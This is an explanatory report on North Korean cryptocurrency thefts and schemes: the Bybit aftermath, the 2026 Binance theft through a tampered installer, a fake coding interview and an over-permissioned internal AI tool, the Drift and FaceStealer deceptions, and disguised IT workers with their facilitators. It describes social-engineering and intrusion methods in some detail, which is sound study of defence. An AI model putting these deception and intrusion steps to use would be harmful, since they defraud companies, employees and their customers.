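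Opinions differ on how much Bybit was to blame for using Safe. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, which sells companies a competing system, told the New York Times that Safe suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions. Safe replied that some of the industry's largest organisations relied on its products. Zhou said he had "a lot of regrets" and should have paid more attention to the matter.

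### How Bybit stayed open

Bybit did not have enough ether of its own to replace what it had lost, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. They took out more than $4 billion by the next day, according to the CoinDesk article that MSMT cites. (MSMT's text has "$4 million", evidently a slip.) The Armchair Trader's *The ByBit Hack* puts the total for the weekend at over $5 billion, more than three times the amount stolen.

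Zhou kept withdrawals open and said that Bybit processed all of them within 12 hours. Bybit replaced the stolen ether by drawing on company reserves and borrowing from other firms. A rival exchange, Bitget, lent it 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, without interest or collateral. Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* reports that Bybit secured some 447,000 ether within three days, and that Zhou announced it had fully covered the shortfall. Bybit covered its customers' losses long before anyone had recovered much of the stolen money.

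Bybit's size helped it stay open as much as support from its friends did. Bybit held at most $20 billion, and the theft took roughly 7 per cent of that. WazirX lost 45 per cent of its users' assets in a theft less than a sixth as large, and stopped normal operations. DMM Bitcoin closed down after its own theft.

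## How was $6.3 billion taken from Binance in 2026?

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They reached the software that signs transfers automatically, so they didn't need anyone's approval. In the Bybit theft, they had needed three executives to approve a false transfer.

Nearly everything known about the hackers' method comes from Binance. Early on 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that the hackers had got in through one engineer's laptop. The company soon found more points of entry and published a longer post-mortem on 3 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that Binance called the post-mortem a first report and held back some technical details so that other attackers could not use them.

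Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, called the theft a "months-long campaign" and not the result of "one mistake or one breach", according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). Binance has an interest in making the attackers look brilliant, but much of the post-mortem is embarrassing for the company, and those parts are easier to believe.

### June: a tampered installer

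In June an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems, whom Binance calls Engineer A, was trying to set up an AI coding assistant. Engineer A searched for Homebrew, a free program that developers use to install other software on Macs, and clicked on a malicious advertisement that led to a tampered copy, as Muncaster reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026).

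Binance's security team noticed something odd, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. This made any stolen passwords useless, but the hackers had already learned what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets, and Binance had no similar remedy for that.

The hackers may have reached a Binance wallet engineer in June by luck, without targeting the company, because an advertisement like this can catch anyone who searches for the program. They may have realized only afterward whom they had reached.

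### September: a coding assignment

The next victim, Engineer B, was looking for a new job. B's profile on a genuine recruitment platform mentioned Binance, and in September someone posing as a project director wrote to B there. The company this person claimed to work for did not exist.

A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos, apparently to build trust. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) also describes a video call with a supposed chief executive. Near the end of the second interview, the hackers told Engineer B to download a coding assignment, which B did on a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran hidden code that replaced part of a legitimate development tool and gave the hackers control of the computer. Binance's security software did not detect it.

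Hackers had already used fake recruiters against Sky Mavis and Ginco, and probably against Safe. Binance knew about the trick, because it had stopped other fake job offers that year. But an employee who is quietly looking for another job is unlikely to ask their employer's security team whether a recruiter is genuine.

Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra argues in Muncaster's article that companies should expect staff to attend interviews on company time, and should control what a work laptop can download and run. He concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting work. Developers often download and run unfamiliar code, so the assignment would not have looked unusual.

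### 20 October: the internal AI tool

Engineer B does not seem to have worked on the wallets, so the hackers still had to reach someone who did. On 20 October, they worked from B's computer and used an AI tool that Binance ran for its staff to take over the computers of Engineer A, whose previous computer Binance had replaced in June, and Engineer C, a wallet developer.

How the tool helped the hackers is not public. Binance later rebuilt it along with its access controls, which suggests that the tool gave ordinary employees' accounts more access than they should have had. An AI assistant inside a company is most useful when it can read code, search documents and run commands on many systems, so someone who takes over one employee's account may be able to use all those permissions. The hackers may instead have used the tool to pass malicious code to colleagues who trusted it. The Jerusalem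 Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* presents the case as a warning about AI security in the workplace, which seems fair on either explanation.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the tool acted on its own initiative. The hackers seem to have used it much like any badly secured internal system. It is also unclear how much they depended on it. They controlled B's computer for several weeks before they reached A and C, perhaps because they could find no easier route or were being careful.

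The attackers found a token, a piece of data that grants access, on Engineer A's machine. It let them place new containers (self-contained packages of software) on Binance's servers. Having controlled only a few laptops, they could now control software running next to the wallets.

### 29 October: the signing service

Nine days later the hackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from Engineer A, and deployed a container with a malicious script. The script gave them access to the service that signs Binance's transactions.

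A large exchange handles too many withdrawals for a person to review each one. Instead, software checks that the customer requested the withdrawal, and a separate signing service then produces the signature that the cryptocurrency network requires. The hackers appear to have bypassed these checks by sending their requests directly to the signing service.

Binance said it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. This is plausible, because hackers who can make the service sign don't need the key. Binance had also spread its signing across several systems, so no single machine held a complete key to steal. But as at Bybit, splitting up the signing helped little once the hackers controlled the request that every signer received.

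The table combines times from Muncaster and from Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:15–19:56 | The hackers use Engineer C's computer to deploy their container and run the script |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets send out 233.46 million XRP; other hot wallets send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
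| 00:10, 30 October | Binance finishes cancelling the hackers' authority over one of the wallets |

(XRP, SOL and OP are the currencies of three smaller networks.)

### Why the transfers went on for almost four hours

The first transfers, which came to almost $400 million according to Greig, prompted Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals. Another $1.4 billion still left in bitcoin, and the hackers made some 50 further transactions by other means. If the total was $6.34 billion, those transactions must have come to about $4.5 billion, and roughly 94 per cent of the money left after the first transfers. If Binance had been able to stop everything after those first transfers, the theft would have been about the same size as several others.

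After Binance suspended withdrawals, the hackers could still move coins without going through its withdrawal system. On the Ethereum network, an account holder can sign an authorisation that lets a program act for the account. This feature, known as EIP-7702, has ordinary uses, such as combining several payments into one. The hackers had already used the signing service to create these authorisations for Binance's accounts, and suspending withdrawals did not cancel them.

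To end the hackers' authority, Binance had to use its accounts to sign new instructions cancelling the old ones. It had no procedure for this and had to devise one while the money was leaving. Radar Digital adds that the distributed signing system, which protected Binance against key theft, made the job harder because there was no single key that could cancel the authorisations at once.

This explanation covers only Ethereum and networks built like it. Bitcoin has no equivalent feature, so the $1.4 billion in bitcoin must have left some other way, perhaps before the suspension took full effect.

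As in the Bybit theft, the hackers used one genuine approval to change who controlled the coins. Limits on payment size would not stop such a request, because it moves no money. A signing system might have stopped it by refusing every change of control that several people had not separately checked. If Binance did not need its wallets to delegate their powers, refusing such requests would have disrupted its operations very little.

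### How much the hackers took

Binance first estimated the theft at around $6.3 billion, then raised the figure to $6.34 billion in its post-mortem. CNA's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in US$6-bn heist* (2026) uses the later figure. The cryptocurrency-tracing firms TRM Labs and Elliptic put the total slightly higher, at $6.36 billion and about $6.4 billion respectively.

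The lowest and highest of these figures differ by less than $100 million, or about 1.5 per cent, which is close agreement by the standards of this field. Much of the difference probably comes from the prices used. The hackers took many different coins over almost four hours, so an analyst who values each coin when it moved will get a different total from one who uses the end-of-day price. Outside firms also have to judge from the public ledgers which transfers belonged to the theft, so they may include some that Binance leaves out.

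These amounts are all gross, based on the coins' value when the hackers took them. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

### Who was responsible, and who paid

The US Secret Service joined the FBI in blaming TraderTraitor for the theft. North Korea denies the accusation. Greig notes that the attack Binance described resembles dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. But so many firms and governments have described the fake coding test that other criminals could copy it.

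The attribution is probably right, but there is less public evidence for it than there was for Bybit, because outside investigators have not yet published findings from Binance's computers. Outsiders have to rely on the agencies' statements, the movement of the coins and the company's own account.

Binance promised within hours to cover all losses with company money and its SAFU fund, an emergency reserve for customers. It suspended deposits and withdrawals while it secured its systems, and reopened both on Sunday 1 November. Radar Digital reports that by the end of October Binance had replaced 98 per cent of the coins in the affected currencies and was still buying the rest.

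Customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). That is about three-quarters of the amount stolen, whereas Bybit's customers withdrew more than three times the amount stolen from that exchange. Binance's size may have reassured people. The suspension of withdrawals may also have helped by preventing a run during the first two days, a period in which Bybit had let everyone withdraw. No customer seems to have borne a lasting loss, though the evidence is mostly Binance's own statements about its reserves.

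### Outside reviews

Binance said on 3 November that it had hired a security company to check its findings. Three weeks later it announced more reviews, by Google's Mandiant, which had investigated the Bybit theft for Safe, and by two blockchain security firms, SlowMist and Verichains. Bulusu reports the appointments in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) describes Verichains' task as a comprehensive independent security review.

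None of these firms appears to have published results by early December, and their reviews may not settle what happened in October. According to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026), the reviews are meant to validate Binance's current security and assess how well it is prepared for the future. That is different from checking the post-mortem step by step. Several points in the post-mortem need checking, above all what the AI tool allowed the hackers to do and how the bitcoin left. Binance has already revised its account once, after first blaming a single laptop, and the account remains preliminary until someone outside the company has examined these points.

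### Fifty-seven attempts that failed

Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. According to Greig, these attacks used fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software. If that count is roughly right, Binance lost $6.3 billion despite stopping nearly all of the suspected North Korean attacks against it that year.

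Repeated attempts put defenders at a disadvantage. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 58 attempts, of which 57 failed and one worked.

| Share of attempts the defence stops | Chance that at least one of 58 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 69% |
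| 99% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

Against this many attempts, a defence that stops 99 in 100 would still let at least one through almost half the time. To be reasonably safe, Binance would have had to stop about 999 in 1,000.

The hackers can profit even if many attempts fail. The $6.34 billion averages about $109 million for each of the 58 attempts, before subtracting any frozen funds or laundering costs. Nobody has published what an attempt costs, but a few fake profiles, some malware and several weeks of a small team's time must cost a tiny fraction of that. A failed attempt also seldom has consequences for people in North Korea, because foreign police can't reach them.

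Real attempts are not independent, however. Binance caught the June infection, and may even have counted it among the 57, but the hackers still learned from it whom to target. When attackers learn from a failure like this, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Defenders learn too, since malware they have found once is easier to block again. It isn't clear which side learned more at Binance.

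The count also leaves out any attempt that Binance didn't notice. The September intrusion would not have been counted until the money began to leave, and any other intruder who got in and found nothing worth taking would not have been counted either. There were therefore probably more than 58 attempts, and there may have been more than one successful break-in.

It is also unclear what Binance counts as an attempt. Fifty messages to fifty employees could be one attempt or fifty. Some of the 57 may have been crude emails that a filter deleted, while others may have nearly reached the wallets. The attempts are also only "suspected" to be North Korean, so ordinary criminals may have made some of them. Binance has some reason to report a high number, because blocking many attacks makes the successful one look more forgivable.

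Even if the count were perfect, one success in 58 attempts would be too little data to estimate the success rate precisely. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so Binance could have been very unlucky to be robbed at all, or lucky to last until October.

The hackers could also try many companies, and needed only one of them to make a mistake. Earlier in the year, North Korean hackers allegedly took about $290 million from the trading platform Drift, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the loss of nearly $300 million at another cryptocurrency firm, KelpDAO. In October the exchange Bitget accused North Korea of stealing more than $387 million, Greig reports. The group's overall success rate can't be calculated without counts like Binance's from the other companies it targeted, including those it failed to rob.

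## How do fake recruiters, investors and video calls win a victim's trust?

Roberts reports in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (2026) that the fake recruiter who deceived Binance's Engineer B made contact on LinkedIn. The recruiter asked for something that real recruiters routinely ask for, and North Korean hackers have used similar requests against thousands of other people. They also pose as business partners and as the target's friends. Some of these schemes take small sums from many victims, while others take hundreds of millions of dollars through a few people.

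### The job interview

On 18 September 2026, seven security agencies published a joint warning about a North Korean group they call WaterPlum. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) lists two agencies each from Japan, the United States and Germany, and one from Australia. According to the security firm Recorded Future, many security researchers call the group or its campaign Contagious Interview and first documented it in November 2023.

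WaterPlum's hackers pretend to be hiring software developers. They often impersonate real AI or cryptocurrency companies and sometimes use recruiting services, according to *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026). They contact people through social media and freelance sites, then set a technical test during the interview. Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026) quotes a typical request: "I would like to verify your technical abilities". The applicant downloads a file to complete the test, and the file installs malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallet credentials.

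An applicant has little reason to find this odd, because employers do set coding tests and recruiters are normally strangers. The applicant also wants the job, which makes it awkward to refuse the test or demand proof that the company is genuine. A freelancer usually has no security department to consult.

Some targets notice the deception. *Lazarus Group Targets Crypto-Wallets and Financial Data while employing new Tradecrafts* (Di Santo, 2024) describes how a supposed recruiter approached a blockchain developer on LinkedIn in November 2024. The recruiter offered work on a game that suited the developer's experience, then asked the developer to download and run some code as a skills test. During the conversation, small details made the developer suspicious enough to inspect the code, which contained hidden malicious scripts. The hackers had heavily scrambled the scripts, so a quick look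 might not have been enough to find them.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices in about 100 countries (Greig, 2026, *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*). The hackers took funds or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. They stole at least $10.71 million, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026).

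The published figures don't include the number of people WaterPlum approached, so its success rate is unknown. In 2022 Google warned of another recruiter campaign, in which hackers posing as recruiters from Disney, Google and Oracle had targeted 250 people at ten organisations, but Greig doesn't report how many were deceived. The numbers approached and deceived are both known for the Bangladesh Bank theft (at most 26 and about three), but one bank in 2015 is a poor guide to how developers respond today.

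The agencies say WaterPlum works under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department. Eleven months earlier, MSMT had listed the group's affiliation as unconfirmed. Part of the new evidence links WaterPlum to disguised IT workers. Both groups used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms (places where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running), and some of WaterPlum's hackers also take IT jobs.

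The $11 million may understate what the campaign is worth to North Korea. Greig reports that other North Koreans used identity documents stolen from victims to get jobs. The hackers also stayed in some victims' computers after taking their coins, hoping to get into a technology company's systems if the victim later joined one.

### The business partner

Drift is a trading platform on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. It is "decentralised", meaning that programs on the network handle customers' deposits and trades. But the people on its Security Council still had administrative powers over those programs. On 1 April 2026, hackers gained those powers and took about $285 million.

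According to Drift's post-mortem, the deception began in autumn 2025, when several people approached its contributors (people who work on the platform) at a large cryptocurrency conference. They said they represented a quantitative trading firm, which trades using mathematical models, and wanted to connect its business to Drift. Drift found that members of the group went on to "deliberately seek out and engage specific Drift contributors" at other conferences in several countries (quoted in Devitt, 2026, *'Six Months in the Making'*).

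These people understood the technology and knew Drift well. They also had "verifiable professional backgrounds", according to the post-mortem quoted by The Record. Drift says the people its staff met in person were not North Koreans but intermediaries used by North Korea. It is unclear whether the intermediaries knew whom they were working for.

In December and January, the supposed firm opened a vault, a pool of funds on the platform, and deposited more than $1 million of its own money, according to BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained*. The firm also held several working sessions with Drift's contributors. Real trading firms do all of this when they start using a platform, and the two staffs ask each other technical questions and share software.

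The usual ways of checking a new partner made the deception more convincing. A cautious contributor could have looked up the visitors' careers, met them and confirmed that they had money without finding anything suspicious. The deposit must have been especially persuasive, because people expect a thief to take money rather than leave it with them. Even if the hackers never got their $1 million back, it cost them only about 0.35 per cent of what they stole.

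Once they had this trust, the hackers used malware to compromise devices, according to Cryptonewz's *Drift says $270 million exploit was a six-month North Korean intelligence operation* (2026). The security company Aviatrix says they then gained the Security Council's powers. Stone (2026), in *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million*, adds that they tricked Drift's administrators into approving fraudulent transactions. As at Bybit, the people who controlled the money seem to have approved transactions they did not understand.

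Published estimates of the loss range from $270 million to $295 million. Reports on the post-mortem don't say how many contributors the group approached or how many it deceived, though the word "specific" suggests it targeted only a few. Drift's customers have borne most of the loss so far. Stone reported in October that they were getting back about one cent on the dollar, whereas Binance and Bybit covered their customers' losses.

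In April, Drift attributed the theft with "medium confidence" to the team called Citrine Sleet, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* (2026) reports that by June, Drift had confirmed that a North Korean state group was responsible. The same team had probably carried out a similar theft before. Mandiant, which Drift also hired, blamed it for taking about $50 million from the cryptocurrency company Radiant Capital in October 2024, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The hackers had posed as someone the victim knew and sent an infected file over a messaging service.

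Most of this account comes from Drift, which Index.vn quotes as calling the theft "a structured intelligence operation". That description helps to excuse the people who were deceived. But the false firm's deposits should be visible on Solana's public ledger, and six months of conference meetings would have left many witnesses.

### The friend on a video call

The third deception uses people the target already trusts. On 12 November 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI said a scheme they call FaceStealer had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) attributes the scheme to CryptoCore, TraderTraitor's sister team.

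The hackers start with someone whose computer they already control. They take over that person's messaging account, often on Telegram, and lock the owner out. From that account they invite the owner's contacts to a video call, perhaps to catch up or discuss an investment. They can read the old messages, so they can refer to real conversations between the owner and each contact.

The hackers' link leads to their own copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams. When the target joins, the hackers play a video of the friend, which they secretly recorded through the friend's webcam before an earlier fake call. They often add videos of other people to make it look like a group meeting. They then write in the chat as the friend, saying there is a technical problem and not everyone can hear the target. The fix they offer is malware. Meanwhile, they record the target and can use that video to deceive the next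 person.

The supposed sound problem gives the target a reason to install something. It probably also helps explain why the people on screen, who are shown waiting for a meeting to start, don't react to what the target says. Anyone who makes many video calls has had trouble with sound, and keeping several colleagues waiting is embarrassing.

People often check for impostors by looking at the account a message comes from and the face on the call. FaceStealer passes both checks because both belong to the friend. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) said the scheme could deceive even very experienced and security-conscious computer users. Phoning the friend on a known number would be a better check. The hackers may control the friend's messages and video, but to pass this check they would also have to answer the friend's phone.

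The FBI found more than 900 videos of victims, which is the best available clue to the scale of the scheme but not a count of people robbed. The recording begins when someone opens the fake meeting link, so the videos may include people who then refused to install the fix. Others may not have lost anything yet, because in several cases the hackers waited, sometimes for more than a year, for a victim's wallet to fill up before they emptied it. The FBI's alert does not give the number of people invited to these calls.

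If the 900 videos show 900 different people, the thefts average about $440,000 per person recorded. But a few large thefts could account for most of the total, and the published figures don't show how the losses were distributed.

The FBI says the pool of victims grows exponentially, because each victim's contacts become new targets. That could explain how the hackers collected so many videos. Starting from one victim, if every victim led to two more, there would be 1,023 victims in total after nine rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512). But growth like this can't last long in a small industry, because contact lists overlap, somebody has to run each call, and people warn one another.

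The hackers have also begun making deepfake videos of well-known people in the industry, but they still rely overwhelmingly on recordings of real victims.

The hackers also target people who maintain widely used software, whether or not they own cryptocurrency. Earlier in 2026 they targeted a maintainer of a significant JavaScript library, a package of ready-made code that other programmers build into their own software. They staged a Teams call with several participants, at least one of whom the maintainer recognised. The FBI says the hackers were trying to infect software before it reached its users, and that they nearly succeeded. An infected update to a popular library could reach millions of computers.

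### Many small victims or one with access

| Scheme | People approached | People deceived | Victims robbed | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterPlum, December 2025 to July 2026 | Not published | Unknown, but at least 30,000 devices infected | Funds or credentials taken from about 7,000 wallets | At least $10.71 million |
| Drift, autumn 2025 to April 2026 | Not published | Not published | One platform and its customers | About $285 million |
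| FaceStealer, 18 months to November 2026 | Not published | Unknown, but more than 900 videos of victims | Not published | More than $400 million |

WaterPlum took an average of about $1,530 per wallet. The Drift theft was worth more than 26 times as much as all of WaterPlum's thefts combined. To match it, WaterPlum would have had to rob about 186,000 wallets at that average, which would have taken almost 18 years at its pace.

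These averages are rough because the 7,000 wallets include some from which the hackers took only credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*). The average for the wallets they emptied must be higher, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

The gap comes mainly from how much money each victim could reach. A job applicant's laptop usually gives a thief access to only the applicant's own savings, while Drift's administrators could reach money belonging to all of its customers. Spending six months on a few people with that kind of access makes sense for a thief who wants a very large sum, though the same effort wouldn't be worthwhile for an ordinary wallet.

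As with the attempts on Binance, the hackers could still profit if most long approaches failed. If a deception like the one at Drift brings in $285 million when it works, a success rate of about one in 26 would average as much per attempt as WaterPlum made in eight months. That ignores costs, which are probably much higher for a long approach. The Drift hackers needed people to travel to conferences and money to deposit, while WaterPlum could send much the same offer to thousands of developers.

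The failure rate of long approaches is unknown. Drift discovered what its partners were because they robbed it. A company that turned down the same "trading firm" after one meeting might never have realised it had met North Korean agents. The known cases are therefore mostly successes, which makes this kind of deception look more reliable than it is.

The hackers also needed technical skill, because an administrator's access is worth hundreds of millions only to someone who knows how to use it. Crowell & Moring stress that the hackers combined months of deception with technical exploitation.

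The two approaches can also work together, because a campaign against thousands of people may reach a few with valuable access. This could be partly why WaterPlum's hackers stay in a victim's computer after emptying the wallet. Starks reports that they have used stolen information in other operations. It isn't clear how freely they share it with teams outside the Munitions Industry Department, such as TraderTraitor, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

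Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, has linked the Binance theft to dozens of earlier recruitment scams. According to Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), those scams brought in $14.3 million over 18 months. Binance lost about 450 times as much. Chainalysis thinks the hackers used the smaller thefts to perfect their methods. If so, the scams were worth much more to them than the money they brought in.

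Attackers may need little secret information to find people with valuable access. Engineer B's online profile mentioned Binance, and the fake trading firm met Drift's contributors at industry conferences, where people go to meet potential partners.

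## How do disguised North Korean workers get hired and stay hired?

Unlike a fake recruiter, a disguised worker poses as an applicant to a genuine employer, and usually wants to keep the job and collect the salary for as long as possible. An American employer expects a new hire to have a valid identity, an address where the company can send a laptop, and a bank account. People outside North Korea, called facilitators, are paid to lend the worker whichever of these are missing.

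The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment *United States of America v. Christina Chapman* gives the most detailed public account of a placement. Chapman hosted employers' laptops at her homes in Minnesota and Arizona. Prosecutors quote her chat messages with the workers, so readers can follow some of the jobs almost day by day.

### One job, from advertisement to pay

A group of North Korean IT workers kept an online folder of interview scripts, sample CVs and 59 job advertisements. One advertisement was for a video streaming engineer at a top-five American television network, which prosecutors call Company 1. The worker who got the job used the name and documents of a real American, "Daniel B." The group had looked him up on a background-check website, where they checked more than 1,700 people in about two years.

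The real Daniel B. had a criminal record, and employers were asking about it. On 15 November 2022 the worker asked Chapman to help invent an explanation. She supplied one, then asked whether the worker knew the real man's race. The worker replied that Daniel B. was black and the worker was Asian.

Many disguised North Korean workers appear on camera in job interviews, some with an altered voice or face, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that these workers increasingly use other people to attend interviews and even to meet employers in person.

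Company 1's laptop reached Chapman's home on 16 November, because the worker had given her address as a permanent residence. She put a handwritten note on it with the names of Daniel B. and the employer. On 21 November, the first day of the job, she installed a program that let the worker control the laptop from abroad. When it didn't work properly at first, the worker wrote, "I have to meet team in 30 mins," and she installed it again. From then on, Company 1 would have seen its laptop connecting from a house in the United States.

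Remote control had limits. Company 1's IT staff wanted to set up the laptop in a session that involved restarting it several times, and the worker couldn't do that from abroad. Chapman had to be there to restart it. She joined the video call as "Daniel", with her microphone off, and thought of an excuse in case anyone asked why Daniel was on two devices. (The indictment dates these messages to November 2023, but agents had searched her home the month before, so they are almost certainly from 2022.)

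Disguised workers' daily work is ordinary. Fortune reports that they write and test code, discuss bugs, join team video calls and chat with colleagues. Many live in groups of four or five in China or Russia.

Company 1 paid "Daniel B." a total of $121,213. At least two of the payments were paper cheques, which Chapman endorsed in his name and deposited in her own account. Prosecutors trace the next step most clearly for a different job. On 19 May 2022 an employer deposited $8,662.14 in her account, and four days later she sent the same amount to a payment account whose holder gave an address in the Chinese border city of Dandong. Employers reported the wages to the US tax authorities under the stolen names, so the real Daniel B. appeared to have earned $154,716 in two years from jobs he never had.

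### Christina Chapman

In March 2020, a stranger contacted Chapman on LinkedIn and, according to Michigan Public (2025), asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. From October 2020 she helped overseas workers get and keep American jobs. She received their laptops, logged in to them (sometimes daily), fixed technical problems, posted forms and passed on wages. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, many of them to Dandong.

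By 2023 she had so many clients that they competed for her time. When one demanded that she set up a laptop immediately, she replied that she would tell the people starting work the next morning "that Yuri says he's more important". She also had to remember which workers knew about each other, because she had got some into trouble by mentioning names.

Agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The authorities counted 309 American companies and two foreign ones as victims, along with 68 people whose identities the workers had stolen. They put the scheme's revenue at more than $17 million, up from at least $6.8 million in the indictment a year earlier. The later announcement doesn't explain the increase, though investigators may have found more payroll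 records.

The 309 companies can't all have had a laptop in her house on the day of the search. Prosecutors list 60 jobs for which she hosted the laptop, held under at least 34 names. The other companies probably include some that had already got their equipment back or that took on workers through staffing firms.

On 11 February 2025 Chapman pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors asked for nine years in prison. On 24 July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years, followed by three years of supervised release. She also had to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans and pay a further $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help.

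### What facilitators know and earn

Chapman's fees averaged about $7,400 a month over the two years for which prosecutors have her invoices, or about 1 per cent of the scheme's revenue. In February 2022 she charged $4,325 for work on 15 identities at 17 companies, roughly $250 per job. One of the workers whose wages went through her account took home more than that in a day.

Workers pay more for other kinds of help. One offered Chapman 30 per cent of any paper cheque she could get someone to cash. MSMT describes a Japanese case in which people who lent a worker their identity documents and bank accounts kept about 10 per cent of the payments.

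Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. Her lawyers said she did not at first understand how serious the scheme was or that it was illegal. Prosecutors charged that she knew the workers were foreigners abroad using other people's identities, but did not charge that she knew their nationality. I find it believable that she didn't know about North Korea, despite the parcels to Dandong. I find it much harder to believe that she thought the work was legal, at least by the end. In August 2023 she told several workers that she could go to "FEDERAL PRISON" for falsifying employment forms, and the next month she complained that a worker wanted her assistant to handle "a stolen identity". She said her assistants did not know about the borrowed identities.

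The people who do the physical work may know very little about the scheme. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that North Korean workers look for Americans in financial difficulty and advertise simple freelance tasks, such as keeping a laptop at home. Some claim to be Chinese and to need a temporary American presence. Others pretend to be refugees from the war in Ukraine.

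Some facilitators supply identities and computer hosting in bulk. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas IT workers could buy or rent identities, and he paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department also reports that in autumn 2023 a customer who was unhappy with the service at the Virginia laptop farm told him to send the computer to Chapman instead.

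Polish police arrested Didenko in 2024. MSMT says he had supported at least 300 North Korean workers, and that soon after his arrest some of them lost jobs at two or more American companies because they could no longer reach their laptops. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". That seems right for salaried American jobs, where somebody in the country has to receive a laptop and restart it, but a freelance contract may require only an online account.

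A facilitator with dozens of laptops is also an easy target for the police. The FBI says the workers now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes raids that fit this pattern, in which agents took 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, an average of fewer than five per home. But every extra home adds another person who might talk to the police, and long prison sentences give that person a reason to. Kejia Wang of New Jersey was sentenced to 108 months for helping to run a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

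Some of the workers have also begun to hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to send out applications, sit interviews or write the code. They pay the freelancers a fraction of the salary and act mainly as middlemen.

### The new hire at KnowBe4

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise deception, hired a disguised North Korean worker in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. According to *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, by the company's founder (Sjouwerman, 2024), KnowBe4 held four video interviews with the applicant, who matched the photograph on the application. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American.

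KnowBe4 sent the new engineer a Mac, which began to load malware as soon as it arrived. Security software raised the alarm at 9.55 p.m. on 15 July. When the security team asked about it, the engineer claimed to be following a guide to fix a slow router, could not come to the phone, and then stopped replying. The team cut off the computer at about 10.20 p.m. New employees at KnowBe4 have very limited access, and the company says it lost no data.

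KnowBe4 caught the worker because of the malware and the worker's poor excuse for it, after the hiring process had failed to raise the alarm. If the engineer had done the job and installed nothing suspicious, KnowBe4 might have kept paying for months. Sjouwerman later advised companies not to rely on references by email and to be suspicious of new hires who want their laptop sent somewhere other than home. This advice is sensible, but it would not have caught "Daniel B.", who gave Chapman's address as his own.

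### Why employers miss them

Much of what a disguised worker does looks like ordinary remote work. Many honest employees also use remote-access software, move house or keep their cameras off. A company that never meets its programmers has few other ways to spot an impostor.

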